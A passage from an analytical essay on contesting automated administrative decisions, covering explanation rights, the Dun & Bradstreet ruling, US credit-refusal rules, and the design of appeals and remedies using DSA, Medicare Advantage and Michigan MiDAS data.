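Here y is the fact the office wants to know, x is the person's true features, x̃ is the recorded features, p is the true probability, p̂ is the model's estimate, and τ is the threshold, which is 60% under the costs assumed earlier. A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the one the person's actual situation calls for, d̂(x̃) ≠ d*(i). It is epistemically contestable if it differs from the one the true probability calls for, d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x). Suppose 70% of people in certain circumstances have been overpaid. Billing all of them is epistemically correct because 70% is above the threshold, but 30 in every 100 owe nothing and have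 normative grounds to contest.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three common kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, can show only that a model is wrong somewhere near a person's case, even when her intuitions about what is reasonable are correct. In one example, a model trained on German credit data refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. If both requests deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but perhaps it should have refused both. The model was a deliberately overfitted decision tree with 68% accuracy, while approving everyone would have been 70% accurate.

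That oddity would not justify approving the loan, but it would arguably meet Huang and Grote's standard for triggering a review. Counterfactuals can therefore justify starting a review even when they are not enough to determine its outcome.

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. One is predictive multiplicity, which is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the office trains ten models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, and six would bill a claimant while four would not. At least four are wrong whatever the right answer is, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance of error is at least the share of models on the minority side.

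That minimum can never exceed 50%, so disagreement alone cannot show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. Disagreement is better used to trigger a review. The theorem also assumes that the records are correct. If all ten models used the same £2,100, they might well agree that the claimant owes £600.

Another kind of evidence, and the one that fits the claimant's case, is proof that the recorded features are wrong. If she can prove that she earned £900, and the model's output for that figure would not have led to a bill, the office can defend its demand only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people their recorded data and a limited number of what-if tests, much as Huang and Grote do.

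The remaining kind is overruling evidence, which the model never used. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and early drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that, with perfectly estimated probabilities, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the proof holds only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose an office uses a threshold of 60% to bill claimants for overpayments, and 100 claimants each seem 65% likely to have been overpaid. The office bills them all, 35 of them wrongly. New evidence then puts half of them at 58% and the other half at 72%. The office now bills only the second half, 14 of them wrongly, and misses 29 overpaid people in the first half, so it makes 43 errors instead of 35.

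The extra evidence still helps because it cuts wrongful demands from 35 to 14. On the costs assumed earlier, the office's decisions are worth £1,500 more in total. An office judging new evidence should therefore consider the cost of the mistakes it prevents as well as their number.

### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good, and the agency refused to tell her more, citing trade secrets.

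In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. Its main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between its actual assessment and the result it had given the person assessed.

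The judges said that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation resembles a counterfactual, but a court should not accept every counterfactual. The one about declaring £2,100, for example, would not help the claimant contest her debt.

The GDPR's ordinary right of access is more useful to her. The court noted that people can use it to check the accuracy of their data, and it applies whether or not software decided alone. A copy of her data would show the £2,100 even if a caseworker had approved the notice.

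CK also wanted to check that the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving her the formula, the values assigned to her and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The EU court did not require Dun & Bradstreet to give her all of this. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides what the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. A company therefore cannot prevent review by calling its formula secret, but someone in CK's position may have to rely on a judge to check it for her.

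### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require American lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal or tell them how to request those reasons. This duty applies whether a person or software made the decision. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, addressed lenders' use of AI and concluded that they may not choose reasons from its sample checklist unless those reasons accurately and specifically describe the real ones.

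The CFPB has since become less strict. It withdrew many guidance documents in 2025, but withdrawing a circular would not remove a duty that comes from the Act. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes that took effect in July 2026, none of which removes the duty to give reasons. One makes some reasons less useful by ending the rule's "effects test" for practices that disadvantage a protected group without openly singling it out. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. An applicant who learns that her rental history counted against her may now find it harder to challenge that practice under Regulation B.

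A person can also be given the true reason for a decision without learning that it was based on a wrong figure. If a lender records an applicant's income as $14,000 instead of $41,000, "income too low" is the actual reason for the refusal, but it doesn't show her the mistake. If the figure came from a credit report, she can get a free copy of the report and dispute the figure, as Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* explains. Her rights may be different if the lender got the figure elsewhere.

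Colorado's new AI law will go further from January 2027. Banks will have to disclose their use of AI and show customers all the data it used to refuse a loan or a new account, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). An applicant shown this data would see the $14,000 without having to guess that something was wrong.

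### Is there a right to an explanation?

Laws can grant a right to an explanation without settling whether people are morally entitled to one. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases that entitlement on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is being able to have a say in an institution's rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. She argues that powerful institutions are fair and legitimate only if people who cannot realistically avoid them have these abilities. She concludes that people have a right to explanations because secrecy and complexity threaten these abilities, explanations are usually necessary to protect them, and the burden of explaining is tolerable.

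Vredenburgh argues that evidence of a mistake would not serve most people as well as an explanation. Behm never got an explanation, but after a friend told him that he had scored "red" on the personality test, his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people given the same evidence, she argues, would not have seen its significance, because they would not have known why employers used the test or whether those reasons were good. She wants institutions to state their rules and the main reasons for them.

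A simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, while a detailed one may be too difficult for her to use and too expensive for the office to personalise. Vredenburgh proposes describing the rules in general terms and providing free experts to help people apply them. Welfare caseworkers in Indiana once gave this kind of help. After the state tried automating its eligibility process, people received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which document or signature was missing.

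She uses Robodebt to show that general explanations can work. Once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, people could see why their debts might be wrong without learning how the system had handled their own files. Such explanations work when the rule itself is at fault. The claimant whose file contains her colleague's wages could read a perfect explanation of the rule and find nothing wrong with it, so she also needs to see her own data.

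Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Some critics object that demanding more of algorithms than of human officials sets a double standard. Vredenburgh avoids that objection because her argument applies equally to human bureaucracies. Others doubt that ordinary people can use explanations at all. Huang and Grote describe alternatives to explanations, such as studying a system's effects on society or having independent institutions certify its safety, as happens with medicines. They reply that these leave the affected person with no active part in her own case.

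Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, worries instead that explanations can increase the state's power over people. Suppose a child protection system told parents they could keep their child if they moved house or sought mental health treatment. They would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. Publishing technical details would mostly empower the experts who could interpret them. Pamuk would rather have governments publicly justify the whole system, including what it optimises and who gains or loses from it.

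That could have helped the public challenge Robodebt's averaging rule before it produced hundreds of thousands of debts. It would not get one claimant her £600 back, because an office can justify its system well and still hold the wrong payslip. Her own data would be the easiest explanation to provide, and objections about complexity carry little weight when the explanation is a figure for her own pay. But Vredenburgh accepts that even a good explanation cannot overturn a refusal of benefits if there is no appeals process in which to use it.

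## Designing appeals and remedies

The claimant can prove that £1,200 of her colleague's wages ended up on her record, but whether that gets the £600 demand cancelled depends on how the office runs its appeals. Published figures from two large systems help in judging the main design choices. One is Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans choose instead of government-run Medicare. Its insurers require advance approval for many treatments, and patients can appeal a refusal. The other is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which lets people challenge online platforms' decisions about posts and accounts, either by complaining to the platform under Article 20 or by taking the dispute to an independent out-of-court body under Article 21.

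### Notice, complainants and deadlines

People cannot appeal a decision they don't know about. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified them in time to appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The benefits office would repeat that mistake if it posted its demand to an old address and allowed one month from the date on the letter. The claimant might first learn of the debt when her payments fell, after her right to appeal had expired. The month should start when she receives the letter.

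Users need to know where to appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to tell users about their options, yet few go to an outside body. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 complaints that users had lost. Some users who lost no doubt accepted the platform's answer. But EU regulators have reached a preliminary finding that Meta's process for challenging decisions breaches the Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

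A rule on who may complain also determines which mistakes come to light. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the Article 21 bodies, accepts disputes about content that a platform has left up as well as content it has removed. Disputes about content left up made up 39% of its eligible cases in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Someone who publishes a hateful post has no reason to complain that it is still online, so a process open only to people who post content would miss that mistake. In Medicare Advantage, doctors can appeal for their patients. A benefits office could likewise let advisers appeal for claimants.

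Platforms may suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in six months, nearly all on YouTube. Suspensions save staff time but may deter users with good cases, especially when the rules are hard to follow. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, an Article 21 body in Berlin, turned away 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of them because they fell outside the article.

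The reviewer needs a deadline too. Article 21 bodies have up to 90 days, and Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people accept authority more readily when they can have a decision impartially reviewed on a published timetable.

### While the appeal is pending

If the office deducts £50 a week and takes 12 weeks to decide the appeal, it will have collected the whole £600 before it discovers its mistake. The office loses little by pausing the deductions, because it can resume them if the appeal fails. Collecting first can cause harm that a refund doesn't undo. Some people whom MiDAS wrongly accused lost their homes or went bankrupt, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

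An automatic pause gives people a reason to appeal just to gain time, though a short deadline for the reviewer limits how much they gain. A pause is harder to justify when waiting would harm someone else, as when a platform has removed a violent threat. And an insurer cannot pause a refusal without paying for the treatment, so patients need a fast decision instead. Since 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had seven days to decide a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one.

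When evidence is missing, the rule on burden of proof determines who loses. Appeals Centre Europe gives a platform 30 days to hand over the disputed content. If the platform doesn't, the centre may decide for the user by default. This puts the burden on the side that holds the record. Michigan once put the burden on the people accused of fraud. Carr reports that when people challenged the fraud findings against them, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for those findings. The claimant's payslip should be enough to make the benefits office prove its figure, since the office can ask her employer more easily than she can.

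### The reviewer and the record

A reviewer who answers to the original decision-maker may be reluctant to overrule it. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and the federal insurance marketplace don't have this automatic step. In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

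The US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers review their own refusals more carefully when they know an outsider will review them next. That is plausible, but the three groups of patients also differ in age, health and the treatments they need, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of independent review.

Even an independent reviewer needs access to the record. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could examine the relevant content in fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. Across all its disputes, 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions (72%) were default decisions.

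### Remedies

Platforms did not have to act on those default victories, because Article 21 decisions are not binding. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, report that platforms ended up handling content as that body had recommended close to 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% of the time at Meta's platforms. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* reports that most content a reviewer found to break a platform's rules stayed online.

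The claimant needs a decision that requires the office to do more than cancel the demand. The office should refund what it has deducted and tell any debt collector or credit agency that she owes nothing. It should also correct the payroll record, or the same £2,100 may trigger another flag at the next check. Abiri wants remedies to repair rules as well as outcomes. If the office's software caused the mix-up by matching employees by surname, for instance, correcting one file leaves everyone else with a common surname exposed to the same error.

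### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

After the caseworker's review, the benefits office sent 3,580 notices, of which 1,960 (55%) were wrong. If 10% of the people wrongly charged and 5% of the people correctly charged appeal, and the office decides every appeal correctly, then 196 of the 277 appeals (71%) succeed. The other 1,764 wrong notices stand because nobody appealed them.

The success rate changes with the behaviour of people who owe the money, even if the office makes exactly the same mistakes:

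| Correctly charged people who appeal | Appeals | Share that succeed | Wrong notices left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 212 | 92% | 1,764 |
| 5% | 277 | 71% | 1,764 |
| 10% | 358 | 55% | 1,764 |
| 30% | 682 | 29% | 1,764 |

The success rate of appeals is ew / (ew + (1 − e)r), where e is the share of notices that are wrong, w is the share of wrongly charged people who appeal, and r is the share of correctly charged people who appeal. It equals e only when both groups appeal at the same rate. Making appeals harder could raise or lower the success rate, depending on which group's appeal rate falls by the larger proportion.

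A high reversal rate on appeal does not by itself show how many of the original decisions were wrong. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Successful appeals therefore covered about 9% of all refusals. If every overturned refusal was wrong, the overall error rate was between 9% (if all the unappealed refusals were right) and 98% (if none were). Even 9% may be too high, because some appeals succeeded only after the doctor supplied a document missing from the first request.

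The fall to 67% in 2025 may be partly because the newer figure covers only standard requests at six large insurers, whereas the older one covers all of them.

Under the DSA, platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million internal complaints whose outcomes they disclosed for the second half of 2025, by Maynard's count. Over the Act's first two years, they did so in 30% of 165 million complaints, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Out-of-court bodies ruled against platforms far more often, in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the second half of 2025, though default decisions probably inflate that figure. Appeals Centre Europe ruled against the platform in 59% of the cases where it saw the content, and in 88% when defaults are included.

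Maynard describes the internal reversal rate as the nearest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate, but TikTok's figures show why it is risky to treat it as one. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, yet said that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct, as Social Media Today reported. Both could be true if mostly people with good cases complained, but the totals are harder to reconcile. TikTok reported taking 259 million moderation actions on its own initiative, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). If 2.4% of them were wrong, TikTok made 6.2 million mistakes, but it granted 7.1 million complaints. Some complaints may have concerned other decisions, such as refusals to remove reported posts. The 259 million total is also uncertain, because Trujillo and colleagues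 found only 169 million of those actions in the EU's public database.

Few of these figures say anything specific about AI:

| Appeals | Share that succeeded | Who or what made the original decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 80.7% | Unknown, as insurers do not report their use of AI |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | 67% | Unknown, for the same reason |
| DSA internal complaints, late 2025 | 39.1% | Software and people, in proportions that vary by platform |
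| DSA out-of-court disputes, late 2025 | 85.5% | Software and people |

A bill before the US Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or refuse using technology such as AI. TikTok comes closest to automating its decisions. Its software removed 94.1% of about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026 without human review, according to Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). X, by contrast, labels nearly all its decisions as manual, but Trujillo and colleagues find that implausible given how quickly it makes them.

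### What Michigan found when it reopened every case

Someone has to check unchallenged decisions to learn how many are wrong, and Michigan eventually did this for its MiDAS system, which compared records and issued fraud findings, often with no staff involved. The State of Michigan reported in August 2017 that, of the findings MiDAS made between October 2013 and August 2015, 4,955 (about 7%) had been resolved through appeals and 62,784 had gone unchallenged.

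The auditor had found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. When the state re-examined the unchallenged cases, it reversed 70% of them, or about 44,000, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The appeals had therefore overstated the error rate, as one would expect if people with strong cases were more likely to appeal. But even if every appeal had succeeded, only about a tenth of the wrong findings would have been corrected that way.

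The often-quoted 93% error rate, from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an early batch of cases that the computer decided alone. In the full review, the state reversed 85% of 40,195 such cases. The totals imply that it also reversed about 44% of the 22,589 cases that the computer passed to staff. Staff involvement may have prevented some mistakes, but the cases sent to them may also have differed from the others to begin with.

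The reasons for reversal explain why a class-wide review worked. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits, much the same error as Robodebt's. Reviewers reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures. In another 22.5%, the agency either reached the claimant for the first time and learned something new, or read information that had arrived after the decision. Better notices and a longer deadline might have prevented many of those reversals.

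A reversal here meant that the agency could not support an accusation of fraud. The person may still have received the wrong amount, since reviewers found no overpayment in only 5% of these reversals.

Repayment was slow, and someone accused in late 2013 could wait over ten years for a settlement cheque. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and two years later the state announced refunds of $20.8 million. Those refunds did not cover repossessed cars, lost homes or damaged credit. The state announced a further $20 million in *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022), to settle *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action begun in 2015. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, after the case had twice reached the state's supreme court, and Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people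 could expect their cheques by the end of March.

### Reaching people who do not appeal

The benefits office has four ways to deal with its 1,960 wrong notices:

| Route | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual appeals | Correct 196 notices | 1,764 wrongly charged people never appeal |
| Audit of 200 random notices | Corrects about 110 and shows that roughly 55% of all notices are wrong | The office can ignore the result |
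| Automatic reopening of every notice | Corrects all 1,960, if reviewers have the payslips | Requires 3,580 reviews |
| Collective claim | Can force an unwilling office to reopen cases and pay compensation | May take years |

Reopening every notice would cost £107,400 at £30 a review. On the costs assumed earlier, the wrong notices cause £1.76 million of harm, so reviewing every notice would pay for itself even if the reviews came so late that they prevented only a tenth of that harm.

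A random audit is the cheapest way to find out whether the office should do this. It can also uncover mistakes in people's favour, which nobody appeals. The cause of a successful appeal is a better trigger for reopening cases than a high reversal rate, which depends heavily on who complains. If three claimants win because one employer's payroll software swapped staff numbers, the office can search for every notice that relies on that employer's records. Michigan could have searched for notices based on averaged wages as soon as the first appeals exposed the practice.

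Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use out-of-court decisions to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems. This is sensible when a decision exposes a badly written rule. But the people who complain are not typical of all users, and tuning the software only to their cases could make it worse for everyone else, so platforms would also need a random sample of cases.

Collective claims matter most when an office refuses to look for its own errors. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that a separate federal lawsuit in Michigan ended in an agreement to keep the agency's reforms in place. Such claims need lawyers and a group with enough in common to sue together. The claimant whose file lists a colleague's wages may be the only person affected by her employer's mistake.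 A class action or a search for a faulty rule would then miss her, so she still needs an individual appeal.

### The cost of human review

Michigan responded to MiDAS by banning fraud findings without human verification, in a law the governor signed in January 2017 (Associated Press, 2017). Requiring the same for every automated decision would take a lot of staff time. TikTok's software removed about 98 million uploads in the first half of 2026. Spending one minute on each would occupy about 1,600 full-time moderators, and TikTok had 3,738 covering the EU. Spending one minute on each of the 15.4 million complaints from the previous half-year would occupy about 250 moderators.

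The DSA takes the cheaper approach, allowing platforms to remove content automatically but forbidding them, under Article 20(6), to decide complaints solely by automated means. How far the EU enforces this is less clear, and the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) is a formal question to the Commission on that point. Reviewing only complaints also leaves out people who don't complain, so platforms should spend some of the savings on checking random removals.

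The cost argument is much weaker for benefit debts. Wrongly removing a video usually does less damage than wrongly demanding £600, and the office sends thousands of notices rather than tens of millions. It can afford to spend £30 per case to have someone read the payslips before every demand.

AI could still make appeals faster. The safest approach is to let software grant appeals but never refuse them. If a claimant uploads a payslip for £900 and her employer confirms it, the software could cancel the demand that day. It would send every doubtful case to a caseworker. Suppose it granted 120 of the 196 good appeals and, by mistake, 4 of the 81 bad ones. Caseworkers would have 153 appeals instead of 277, so they could spend 18 minutes on each instead of ten in the same total hours. The four mistakes would cost the office £2,400 if each debt was £600.

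Evidence from 2025 supports a quick first look, though not necessarily one by AI. User Rights shows each complaint to the platform before starting a full review, and Eder and colleagues report that platforms then reversed their own decisions in 35.8% of completed cases. The share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. Medicare Advantage insurers typically answered standard requests within about a day in 2025, which KFF attributes partly to AI and electronic systems. But fast answers can still be wrong, and these were first decisions rather than appeals.

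The experiments on human oversight described earlier are mixed on whether AI help would make caseworkers' appeal decisions more accurate. An office could test its own software on past appeals whose correct outcomes it knows, including some where the payroll record was false.
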